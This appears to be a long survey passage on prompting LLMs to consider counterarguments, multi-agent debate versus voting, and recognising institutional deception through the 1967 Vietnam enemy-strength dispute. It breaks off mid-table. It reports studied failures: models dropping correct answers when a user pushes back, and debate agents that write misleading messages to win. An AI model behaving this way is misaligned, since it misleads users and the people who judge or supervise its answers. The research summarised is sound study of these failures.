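Counterarguments should be useful in forecasting, since there are usually arguments on both sides. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models 100 yes/no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts, several of which asked for opposing arguments.

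The table shows how some of these changed the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

| Prompt | Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
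| Pros and cons | List reasons why the event is likely and unlikely | −0.009 |
| Premortem | Imagine that it happened, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Self-critique | Review the reasoning for errors and revise it | −0.004 |
| Simulated debate | Stage a debate before forecasting | −0.003 |
| Overconfidence warning | Be cautious and consider the uncertainties | 0.000 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it step by step | +0.030 |
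| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five candidate answers, weigh each and choose the best | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two differed significantly from the plain request, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found small improvements from the first two and from asking the model to state a general principle, but none from the prompts that asked for opposing arguments.

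Listing pros and cons may still help. The margin of error on the result runs from an improvement of about 0.02, which would be useful, to a slight worsening, so an operator can't count on a benefit.

The prompts also didn't make the models more cautious, the way contrary reasons did with people. Plain forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 15.2 points after listing pros and cons and 15.4 after the premortem. Both prompts tell the model to argue for the event as well as against it, and a model that has just written several good arguments for one side may become more certain.

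In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. One combination had the model give the base rate, pros and cons, a premortem, different scenarios and a frequency before making its forecast. This improved forecasts by an estimated 0.009, the same as pros and cons alone, and the improvement was again not significant. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that forecasting needs other improvements, such as better retrieval or further training.

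### Numbers that pull the answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested it with 62 questions from a prediction game. One asks for the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa. The prompt gives the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and may add a player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. They divided the gap between the model's median answers with each anchor by the gap between the two anchors, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. GPT-4 averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study.

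The researchers then tried several remedies on the 12 questions with players' predictions, which had produced the strongest anchoring. Asking the models to reason step by step, state principles first, reflect on the answer or ignore the prediction didn't reliably reduce anchoring in GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On one question with predictions 8 apart, GPT-4's average answers were 7.5 apart without the instruction to ignore the prediction and 8 apart with it.

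Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better than showing it one. On a question with predictions 16 apart, it averaged 68 without a prediction and 68.5 with both. When it saw only one and reasoned step by step, it averaged about 61 or 76, depending on which one. On the 8 of 12 questions where one prediction was higher than GPT-4's answer without a prediction and the other was lower, its answer with both came close to that original answer. On another question, GPT-4 answered 6 without a prediction and 10 with both, so balancing the evidence works only if there is evidence on both sides.

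Lou and Sun measured how close answers were to the model's unanchored answer, not to the truth. GPT-4 often gave the same unanchored answer all 30 times, perhaps by repeating last week's figure. If the player had some skill, moving towards the prediction could have been reasonable.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also found no remedy that removed anchoring, but reasoning reduced it the most. Lou and Sun's findings on reasoning were different, possibly because they prompted ordinary models to reason, while the later study included models trained to do so.

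General warnings about bias can do harm if the model applies them where they don't fit. *CogBias* (2026) compared prompts that encouraged a bias with matching prompts that discouraged it. The discouraging prompts improved accuracy by 5.9% on questions about social bias and made answers much less dependent on the position of the options, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on questions of judgement. One of these prompts told the model that earlier examples of similar situations "do not reliably predict future performance". Such examples are sometimes reliable predictors, and the best prompts in the forecasting study told models to start from them.

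### How much the user's view matters

A model can also show confirmation bias by leaning towards what the user already believes. It might answer "I think the contract has expired, hasn't it?" differently from the same question asked neutrally. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of an explicit instruction.

The prompts covered ten topics, including abortion, the French Revolution and the angles of a triangle. In one set, the user stated a belief and then asked a yes/no question about it. In the other, the user also told the model to focus on reasons and evidence for the belief, or on those against it. Each belief had an opposite version, and six models answered every prompt ten times.

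A score of 0.5 in the table means no effect. A model that always answered in line with the belief or the instruction would score 1.

| Model | User states a belief | User asks for support or challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.84 |

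According to the study's abstract, models systematically adapt to how a prompt frames a question. The results for stated beliefs are much more reassuring. These beliefs had a statistically significant effect on only two of the six models and four of the ten topics, and no significant effect on the three factual topics.

Instructions to support or challenge the belief had a far larger effect, even on facts. The score was 0.75 for the angles of a triangle, 0.68 for gravity and 0.63 for DNA. A model that always told the truth would score 0.5, because the instruction points to the true answer half the time. If the models always gave the true answer when the instruction pointed to it, a score of 0.75 means that they gave the false answer about half the time when the instruction pointed to that instead. They sometimes defended a "no" on the triangle question by citing curved surfaces, where the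 angles don't add up to 180 degrees, so not every "no" was a plain error.

This is a serious problem for consider-the-opposite prompts, because their wording is very close to "challenge my view." A model that reverses its answer after such a prompt may have found a mistake, or it may have treated the prompt as a request for the opposite conclusion. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) found the same pattern in smaller models. When a model was given one prompt to support a claim and another to challenge it, often exactly one of the two answers was right.

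A user can reduce the risk by asking for the arguments first, then asking for the verdict in a new conversation with a neutral prompt that presents both sides. Adas and colleagues didn't test this, but it keeps the one-sided instruction out of the prompt that produces the verdict.

### Giving up a right answer

A model can change its answer when challenged, even if the challenge contains no argument. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions and kept those it answered correctly. They then asked "Are you sure?" and had it reason before giving a final answer. It abandoned the correct answer 50% of the time.

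A question such as "Are you sure?" gives the model no information about the subject, but in ordinary conversation people mostly ask it when they suspect a mistake. A model that has learned from such conversations may treat the question as evidence that its answer was wrong. To check an answer, it is therefore better to ask the original question again in a new conversation.

The 50% probably overstates the effect of the challenge, because Chua and colleagues assumed that no answers would have changed without it. Some would have, since GPT-3.5 gave its first answer without reasoning and its last one with reasoning, and models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. The test also left out answers that were wrong at first, so it doesn't measure how many errors the same question would have corrected, or whether accuracy would rise or fall overall.

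GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. Adas and colleagues' scores suggest that newer models are less swayed by a user's stated belief, but stating a belief puts less pressure on a model than challenging an answer it has already given.

Arguments can shift a model's position further. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of political and other statements, then asked a third copy to rate its agreement from −10 to 10. The average shift from its rating before the debate ranged from 0.3 to 8.8 points, depending on the model and language. No copy had information the others lacked.

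### Self-correction without new information

When a model reviews its own answer without search or other tools, it relies on the same parameters that produced the answer. The review can catch slips, such as a skipped step in a calculation or a miscounted letter, because the model can get these right. If the model never learned a fact, it can only replace one guess with another or, preferably, abstain.

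The results for self-critique in forecasting and reflection in anchoring fit this explanation. Rereading their own reasoning gave the models no new information about the future. Guided revision works better for faults that are visible in the answer itself, such as stereotypes, than for errors like a wrong date, which looks the same as a right one. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turned five methods that reduce stereotyping in people into instructions for models. Revising answers with these instructions, with or without extra training, ranked above eleven other methods.

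A review also tends to go wrong if it starts from the answer. In another test, Chua and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into GPT-3.5's side of the conversation and asked it to explain its reasoning. This raised the share of final answers that agreed with the inserted one by 33 percentage points, although the prompt made clear that the answer might be wrong. Chain-of-Verification avoids this by hiding the draft while the model checks individual facts.

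Reasoning models often try several approaches and check their work before they answer, so a prompt to reconsider partly repeats what they have already done. That built-in review does help, for example by recovering facts that models had stored but couldn't directly recall. But more reasoning isn't always better. Adas and colleagues ran three of their models at medium and high reasoning settings and found practically no difference in how easily an instruction steered the answer. In the forecasting study, o1 and o1-mini gained no more from elaborate prompts than the other models did.

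### Training a model to resist irrelevant cues

A developer can train a model, rather than instruct it, to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. Chua and colleagues call their method bias-augmented consistency training. The model first answers a question from a neutral prompt. The developer then adds a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B, and trains the model to reproduce its original reasoning. The cue points to a randomly chosen option, so it is sometimes right, and the developer doesn't need to know the correct answer.

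GPT-3.5 was trained on one kind of cue, suggested answers, and tested on new questions with nine kinds of cue. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the rate of a particular wrong answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the answer changed. The middle column shows results for a control model that received similar training without cues.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
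|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A wrong answer already stands in the model's reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The options appear in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect fell by 86% for the trained cue and by an average of 37% for the other eight, though the control accounted for about a third of that 37% drop. The improvement on "Are you sure?" is encouraging because that challenge only pushes the model away from its own answer, whereas a suggested answer pulls it towards a particular option.

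Training made almost no difference to the effect of reordering the options, and it helped only a little when the prompt contained an actual argument for a wrong answer. The model still adopted the wrong conclusion far more often than without the argument. This matters for anyone combining the training with a consider-the-opposite prompt, which adds arguments to the context, some of them for wrong answers.

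If the model's original reasoning was wrong, the training teaches it to repeat the mistake whatever the user says. The cues in the tests were always wrong, so a model that ignored all of them would have done very well. A developer would need to check that the trained model still accepts a correction when the user is right, particularly when the user supplies a source.

### Choosing the wording

There are several ways to ask for counterarguments, and the evidence for them is uneven.

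| Wording | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "List the reasons for and against each answer, then choose" | Schoenegger and colleagues, pros and cons | Small improvement that may be chance |
| "Assume that the answer is B, and examine the case for it" | Moore and colleagues, APriCoT | Better accuracy and less bias in one small model |
| "What evidence would change your answer?" | Schoenegger and colleagues, conditional odds | Worse forecasts |
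| "Be careful not to be overconfident" | Schoenegger and colleagues, overconfidence warning | No effect |

For a question with a short list of possible answers, such as which of four clauses applies, the second wording has the best support. The model should examine each option separately, in its own call if possible, before comparing them. Asking the model to come up with the alternatives itself is riskier. The forecasting prompt that asked for five candidate answers and a choice between them gave the worst results of the 37 prompts tested, although that format is awkward for a question whose answer is a probability.

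Asking a model for reasons before it answers is probably safer than asking afterwards, because it has no answer yet to defend or abandon. Koriat and colleagues found that either order could help people. For models, the results on inserted answers and "Are you sure?" support asking for reasons first.

The third wording did badly in the test that most closely matched it. The model had to list two or three statements that, if true, would make the event more or less likely, then give new odds under each. This worsened its Brier score by 0.023. However, the model only produced hypothetical evidence and did not search for any. The wording makes more sense when the system can search. In the parental leave example, the assistant first answers that the employee can take twelve weeks. If it is then asked what would change this answer, a good reply is "a separate rule for part-time staff". The system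 can search the handbook for that rule, find it on the next page and correct the answer to eight weeks. If the search finds nothing relevant, the system should keep the first answer and say that it found no rule for part-time staff, rather than change the number because of the model's own arguments.

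## Having several models debate an answer

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model, called agents, answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Each agent receives objections and alternatives that it didn't write, unlike a model arguing with itself. Researchers hope that agents that made mistakes will correct them after reading another agent's correct reasoning.

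### How a debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. Its experiments mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. Each copy first answers alone. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response. After the last round, researchers usually take the most common answer.

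In one example, the agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed 225, while another correctly calculated 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong, which gave 560. A round later, it also answered 595.

Du and colleagues found that on arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a majority vote of several agents 69% and debate 82%. On primary-school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, each with a margin of about four points, so the difference between voting and debate could be chance. Debate also raised accuracy on biographies of computer scientists from 66% to 74%. But they didn't compare debate with a vote on the factual tasks, so those results can't show whether the gain came from the discussion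 or from having three answers instead of one.

### What a vote achieves without debate

Suppose five agents independently answer a yes/no question and each has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

A vote therefore raises accuracy from 70% to about 84% without any discussion. But it lowers accuracy when the agents are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread out.

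The gain from voting depends on the copies making independent errors. If five copies make the same error on 30% of the questions and are all right on the rest, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single copy. The errors of copies of one model fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by taking a vote on five agents' first answers, before any agent had seen the others'. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent. In the debates shown, every agent reads all the others' answers.

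| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Two-round debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer, averaged across the two models. But voting alone gained 7.6 points, so adding debate lost about three. For Qwen, the whole loss came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%; the two were level on the other six benchmarks. Du and colleagues had found debate's clearest advantage on arithmetic, so the effect evidently varies a lot with the model and the set-up. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, voting and two-round debate scored within half a point of each other on both benchmarks tested.

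Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Should we be going MAD?*, which tested GPT-3.5 on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. No method did best on all seven. When they chose each method's settings using other datasets of the same kind, the best methods on medical questions were plain voting and Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples and shuffles the options before taking a vote. On the non-medical questions, only voting and one debate design beat a single agent.

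Multi-Persona is a debate design with an "angel" that answers, a "devil" that disagrees and a judge that decides. Its accuracy on medical questions rose by about 15% when Smit and colleagues prompted the devil to agree with the angel 90% of the time, which removes most of the debate. It then beat every other method on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but they had chosen the 90% setting using a subset of the same questions. Strong disagreement worked better on 50 arithmetic problems where the obvious answer is wrong.

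Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined the results of nine studies of debate and other multi-agent systems, including both of these. Compared with voting or with methods given a similar budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74% of comparisons. In 123 results, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of those it was no longer ahead when compared with a vote. These figures show how much the choice of comparison matters, but not how often debate fails in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

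### Why discussion adds so little

Choi and colleagues argue that debate by itself doesn't raise expected correctness. In their mathematical model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. The agent then adds one to an answer's weight each time it sees an agent give that answer.

Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 70% of the time. If it sees five answers, on average 3.5 will be right and 1.5 wrong. Adding these to its weights gives expected weights of 10.5 and 4.5, which is still 70% for the right answer. A particular debate may raise or lower this percentage, but the average stays at 70%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

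The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. This rules out the effect that supporters of debate expect, that a sound argument will persuade more agents than a faulty one. Better evidence comes from Choi and colleagues' experiments, in which the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

Debate can make the final vote worse even when each agent's accuracy stays the same, because agents that have read each other's answers are no longer independent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After three rounds of debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. Unanimity after a debate is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer than unanimity before it.

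He also derives a threshold that matches the one for consider-the-opposite prompts. If each round corrects a share f of the wrong answers and makes a share d of the right ones wrong, accuracy moves towards f/(f + d). With f at 20% and d at 10%, that is 67%, so agents that start at 50% improve and agents that start at 80% get worse with every round.

Choi and colleagues tried to make debates favour correct answers. Preventing agents from changing a correct answer raised average accuracy to about 83%, but this requires knowing the answer already. A practical version had agents keep any answer that matched the majority. This improved the debates, but their average accuracy stayed below the plain vote's 76.9%.

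### When debate has helped

Using different models makes shared errors less likely, but most of the benefit seems to come from the vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three small models with a vote over nine separate answers from the same models. Debate generally did no better than voting. Teams with four different models scored about the same with either method, and debate clearly beat voting in only one configuration, by 2.8 points on MMLU. However, pooling votes from different models beat the best single model by a wide margin.

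*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) reports similar results. A vote among Qwen, Falcon and Gemma models of about 30 billion parameters scored 93.4% on professional medicine questions, compared with 91.2% for a vote among five copies of the Qwen model. Part of that gain could come from Falcon or Gemma being better at medicine than Qwen.

The case for discussion is stronger when agents have different evidence, because discussion can't add facts if they all have the same prompt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested agents with different evidence on a task in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five see criteria that favour a wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six other criteria, which favour the right one.

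Agents that debated got 18.2% of these questions right, below the 25% expected from picking at random. A vote over 30 separate answers from agents with partial evidence scored 1.0% with about the same compute. Debating agents did no worse when the program replaced their colleagues' messages with messages about other questions (24.8%). Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. A single copy of the model that received all the evidence in one prompt scored 92.5%, using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

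This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, and stronger models may share evidence better. Still, combining the evidence is the obvious first step when it fits in one prompt. If one agent has the handbook page on full-time leave and another has the page on part-time leave, the system should give both pages to one model.

Debate can also help when an external check, such as a program that runs the agents' code, can reject bad revisions. In a small test on 80 Python problems, debate with such a check scored 8.7 points higher than a version with irrelevant messages, but the uncertainty range was −1.3 to 18.8 points.

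The agents' instructions matter too. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that competing agents write misleading messages to win, while agents told to reach consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Their collaborative version, which encourages informative and truthful messages, beat earlier debate methods at tasks such as finding errors. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that collaborative debate outperformed adversarial debate. Better designs may exist, since *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that most researchers adopted the same basic design by convention rather than after comparing alternatives.

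### Confidence on both sides

If debate makes models weigh opposing arguments properly, their confidence should move towards the outcome. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this with ten models and six policy motions. Two models took opposite sides, and each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, both privately stated their chance of winning. The first row of the table covers 60 debates between different models. The other two rows cover debates between each model and a copy of itself.

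| Setting | Opening | Rebuttal | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Same model, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Same model, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances of winning should add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning, for a total of at least 150%. Each model stated its confidence before seeing the opponent's latest speech, and two debaters with different information can both reasonably favour themselves, so Prasad and Nguyen slightly overstate the case for a single debate when they call this mathematically impossible. Over many debates, however, well-calibrated debaters must average 50%, and these averaged 83%.

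Debaters became more confident after reading the case against them, even when they debated an identical model. Asking each model to consider explicitly why its opponent could win reduced the increase from ten or eleven percentage points to three (67% to 70%), but confidence was still too high.

These figures concern the chance of winning a policy debate from an assigned side, not the chance that a factual answer is right, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Even so, a system that uses debate should not choose the most confident agent's answer unless tests show that confidence after the debate still separates right answers from wrong ones.

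### Debate before a judge

In another kind of debate, the debaters defend opposing answers before a judge who lacks some of their information or expertise and who then decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems. The debate is meant to help the judge decide correctly, so its results should be compared with the judge's accuracy without a debate rather than with a vote among the debaters.

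According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that debate between models can expose factual errors that a single model would leave in its answer. This fits the idea that debate helps when one participant has information that another lacks. For example, a judge who hasn't read a contract learns from a debater who quotes the clause that disproves the other side's claim.

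The judge must also be able to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one. Prasad and Nguyen used language models to judge their policy debates and found that different judges reached different verdicts, and that the same judge could decide the same debate differently when asked again. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although they had tried to balance the motions. Policy motions have no answer key, so they are harder to judge than questions about a document. For factual disputes, a sensible safeguard is to have debaters quote their sources and to check with software that the quotations are genuine.

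### Getting different views from one model

Copies of a model tend to respond to a leading question in the same way, so a debate between them can reinforce the question's slant. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* describes a method, Mixture of Latent Concept Experts, that creates different viewpoints within a single model. It runs pairs of prompts that differ only in their slant, such as "what evidence supports" and "what evidence challenges" a claim, and averages the difference in the model's activations. Adding or subtracting different amounts of that difference produces several variants of the model. The method then combines the variants' predictions for each token, with weights that depend on how slanted the prompt is.

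The table shows results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The first figure in each cell is accuracy with the original wording, and the second is the share of questions the model answered correctly in all three wordings, the original and two with opposite slants.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 27.0 / 20.8 | 64.2 / 29.9 | 48.8 / 4.4 |
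| Debate among four copies | 30.3 / 0.2 | 60.6 / 12.1 | 33.3 / 2.0 |
| MoLaCE | 45.1 / 23.0 | 74.2 / 59.1 | 51.1 / 23.0 |
| MoLaCE with debate | 55.6 / 15.2 | 73.7 / 58.6 | 60.3 / 32.3 |

Ordinary debate made all three models less consistent across wordings, while MoLaCE made them more consistent. The debate figures are less certain, because nearly all are exact multiples of 1/99. This suggests the debates covered only 99 questions, compared with nearly 800 for the other tests. MoLaCE failed in one case, lowering the share of MMLU questions that Llama answered correctly in all three wordings from 59% to 50%.

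The method needs access to a model's activations, so customers of closed commercial models can't use it. It also can't supply missing facts, since every variant has the same parameters. A second model from another developer is a simpler source of diversity and may supply facts the first lacks.

### When the extra cost is worthwhile

Debate uses many tokens because every agent has to read the others' answers in every round. The three-round debate among five copies of Llama used about as many tokens as 22 single answers. It scored 56.7% on MMLU-Pro, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

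For a question with a short answer, it makes sense to start with independent answers from two or three different models. If they agree, the system can usually stop. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two agents answer and debate only if their answers differ. If they still disagree after the debate, the system summarises it and brings in further agents for a vote. If the models make the same error at the start, the wrong answer will pass the agreement check, so a high-stakes answer still needs a source.

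Before paying for debate on the remaining questions, an operator should test it on questions with known answers against a vote that uses the same models and at least as many tokens. The operator should also keep the first-round answers, to count how many correct ones the debate turned into wrong ones. When the models disagree about a fact that a search could settle, such as a date or a notice period, the money is better spent on looking it up.

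## Getting details right and recognising institutional deception

A claim about a notice period can be settled by reading the contract, because the contract sets the period. A company's accident record or an army's estimate of its enemy is less conclusive, since the organisation that produced it may have had a reason to shape it. Checking a claim against such a record shows only whether the two match. Recognising institutional deception requires examining how the organisation produced the record, who gained from it and what is missing from it, and a model can get every detail of the record right without doing so.

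The 1967 American dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam shows the difference unusually well, because a lawsuit and later declassification revealed much about how officials arrived at their figures.

### The dispute over enemy strength

In 1965 the CIA assigned the analyst Sam Adams to study the Viet Cong, the communist forces fighting the government of South Vietnam and its American allies. He told his story in a 1975 article for Harper's, *Vietnam Cover-up*.

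In 1966 the official estimate of enemy strength, which the military calls the order of battle, was about 270,000. It consisted of about 110,000 regular soldiers, 103,573 guerrillas and militia, 18,553 service troops and 39,175 political cadres. According to Adams's article, the last three figures had not changed in two years. The South Vietnamese had come up with the guerrilla figure in 1964, and American intelligence had never checked it.

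Adams doubted the total because it didn't fit other figures. Captured documents suggested that between 50,000 and 100,000 Viet Cong deserted each year, and allied forces were killing, capturing or wounding almost 150,000 more. An army of 270,000 could hardly survive such losses for more than a year or two. Adams first reported this as good news, then began to suspect that the army was much larger.

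On 19 August 1966 Adams read a captured Viet Cong report that put the number of guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province at just over 50,000. The official figure was 4,500. For Phu Yen province, the Viet Cong figure was 11,000 and the official one was 1,400. Adams wrote a memorandum arguing that the national total might be 200,000 too low, and his superiors returned it without comment. He wrote a second memorandum, which he later found in a safe, in a folder marked "Indefinite Hold".

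Harold Ford's official history for the CIA, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, quotes the cables, so the account of what happened in 1967 doesn't depend on Adams's word. In May the US military headquarters in Saigon (MACV) put enemy strength at 292,000, while the CIA told a senior State Department official that the total was probably around 500,000. In July the colonel in charge of MACV's count told a CIA analyst, by the analyst's account, that he privately agreed with the higher figure but "we have to stay within a total figure of 300,000".

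In September the CIA's George Carver led a team of analysts from several intelligence agencies to Saigon to agree with MACV on one estimate. Carver concluded in a cable home that General William Westmoreland, the American commander, had in effect ordered his officers to keep the Viet Cong total under a "300,000 ceiling". Westmoreland's civilian deputy, Robert Komer, objected to putting any number on the part-time irregulars because this "would produce a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Westmoreland's military deputy had warned in August that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher figure.

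Four days after that cable, Carver accepted a compromise. The two sides agreed on a total of 249,000, a figure of 85,000 for political cadres, and no number for the irregulars.

### An accurate answer that misleads

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how strong the communist forces in South Vietnam were in late 1967, and it replies:

On 13 November 1967, US intelligence agencies issued Special National Intelligence Estimate 14.3-67. They put the enemy's regular forces at 118,000 and the guerrillas at 70,000 to 90,000, for a total of at most 208,000. In July 1966 they had estimated 285,000 to 305,000. In the new estimate, they judged that the guerrilla force had shrunk substantially.

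Every figure and date matches the CIA history, so a claim checker would give this answer a perfect score. But the two estimates counted different groups, and a reader would naturally take the difference between them to mean that the enemy had lost nearly 100,000 troops in sixteen months. Nothing in the answer suggests that someone may have capped the total before the analysts did their work.

Adding that the total "excludes part-time self-defence forces" would not help much, because readers tend to take such a note as a technicality. The estimate itself contained a similar caveat, deep in the text, that the enemy's whole military and political organisation was considerably larger than the figure given. Readers need to know that most CIA analysts working on Vietnam thought the true total was much higher, and that two of MACV's former intelligence officers later testified that the 300,000 limit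 was political.

Scoring sources on details could even rank the wrong one higher. In an interview in the *Oral History Transcript* (1984), Adams admitted that his *Harper's* article had some minor errors in times and dates because he wrote it off the top of his head. A checker would mark the article down for those errors but pass the official estimate.

### The case for an honest disagreement

MACV's officers had serious arguments for leaving the irregulars out. They were hard to categorise, reliable information about them was scarce, and in MACV's view they mattered little to the enemy's war effort. The political scientist James Wirtz argued in 1991 that the dispute arose because different organisations defined an enemy combatant differently. The CIA's *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* likewise refers to "substantial differences within the Intelligence Community".

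Some of Adams's colleagues thought he had gone too far. Carver maintained that the agreed figures were roughly right, because the enemy couldn't follow up the Tet Offensive, its nationwide attack in early 1968. The CIA's head of analysis called the evidence for the higher total "spongy". Another document in the CIA's files quotes a letter to *Harper's* from Rufus Taylor, the agency's deputy director at the time, who wrote that most people there had believed enemy strength was well above the estimate but probably below Adams's figure of 600,000.

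Honest disagreement about whom to count doesn't explain the ceiling, because someone applying a definition decides whom to include and then adds up the numbers. The officer responsible for the official estimate described doing the opposite in a March 1968 letter to his wife, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *The Trouble With Vietnam*: "We started with the answer, and plugged in all sorts of figures". Colonel Daniel Graham, the head of MACV's estimates team, admitted years later that "of course" he hadn't believed the 300,000 figure and had defended it because it was the command's position.

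The timing also suggests that the dispute was more than a clash of definitions. Blood writes in *Intelligence Drama* that the two sides seemed to have reached an understanding early in 1967, and that the fight began after MACV's intelligence branch changed leaders. The new chief may have honestly disagreed with his predecessor, but he was also working under a ceiling. The historian Edwin Moïse rejects Wirtz's account as a misunderstanding. The evidence for the ceiling is strong, but the evidence for any particular true total, including Adams's, is much weaker.

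The dispute went to court after CBS's *The Uncounted Enemy* (1982), a television documentary for which Adams was a consultant, accused MACV of manipulating the figures. Westmoreland sued for $120 million. As a public figure, he had to prove that CBS had made false claims about him, either knowing they were false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. The trial began in late 1984, and MACV's former intelligence chief and the colonel who had run the count both testified against the official figures. Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury. CBS did not pay him or retract anything, but stated that it had never meant to call him unpatriotic or disloyal.

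The case therefore ended without a verdict on either the broadcast or the numbers. Moïse thinks the programme proved deliberate distortion but wrongly let viewers believe that President Lyndon Johnson didn't know about it. The cables support him on the second point. Johnson's national security adviser warned him that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate, so if the figures deceived anyone, it was mainly the public.

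### How much a reassuring report is worth

Suppose a factory may have contaminated a town's water, and experience with similar factories suggests a 30% chance of a hazard. An inspection body then reports that the water is safe. If the body is honest, it reports "safe" 95% of the time when the water is safe and 10% of the time when it isn't. The chance of a hazard after the report is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 4%

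A body that conceals hazards always reports "safe". If there is a 60% chance that this body conceals, a "safe" report has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 when there is a hazard, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98 when there isn't. The chance of a hazard is then

(0.3 × 0.64) / (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 0.192 / 0.878 ≈ 22%

Now suppose five news outlets repeat the body's press release. They add nothing, because all five would have printed it whether or not it was true. A reader who mistakes them for five independent, honest reports multiplies the small error rates together:

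(0.3 × 0.1⁵) / (0.3 × 0.1⁵ + 0.7 × 0.95⁵) ≈ 6 in a million

| How the reader treats the reports | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|
| No report yet | 30% |
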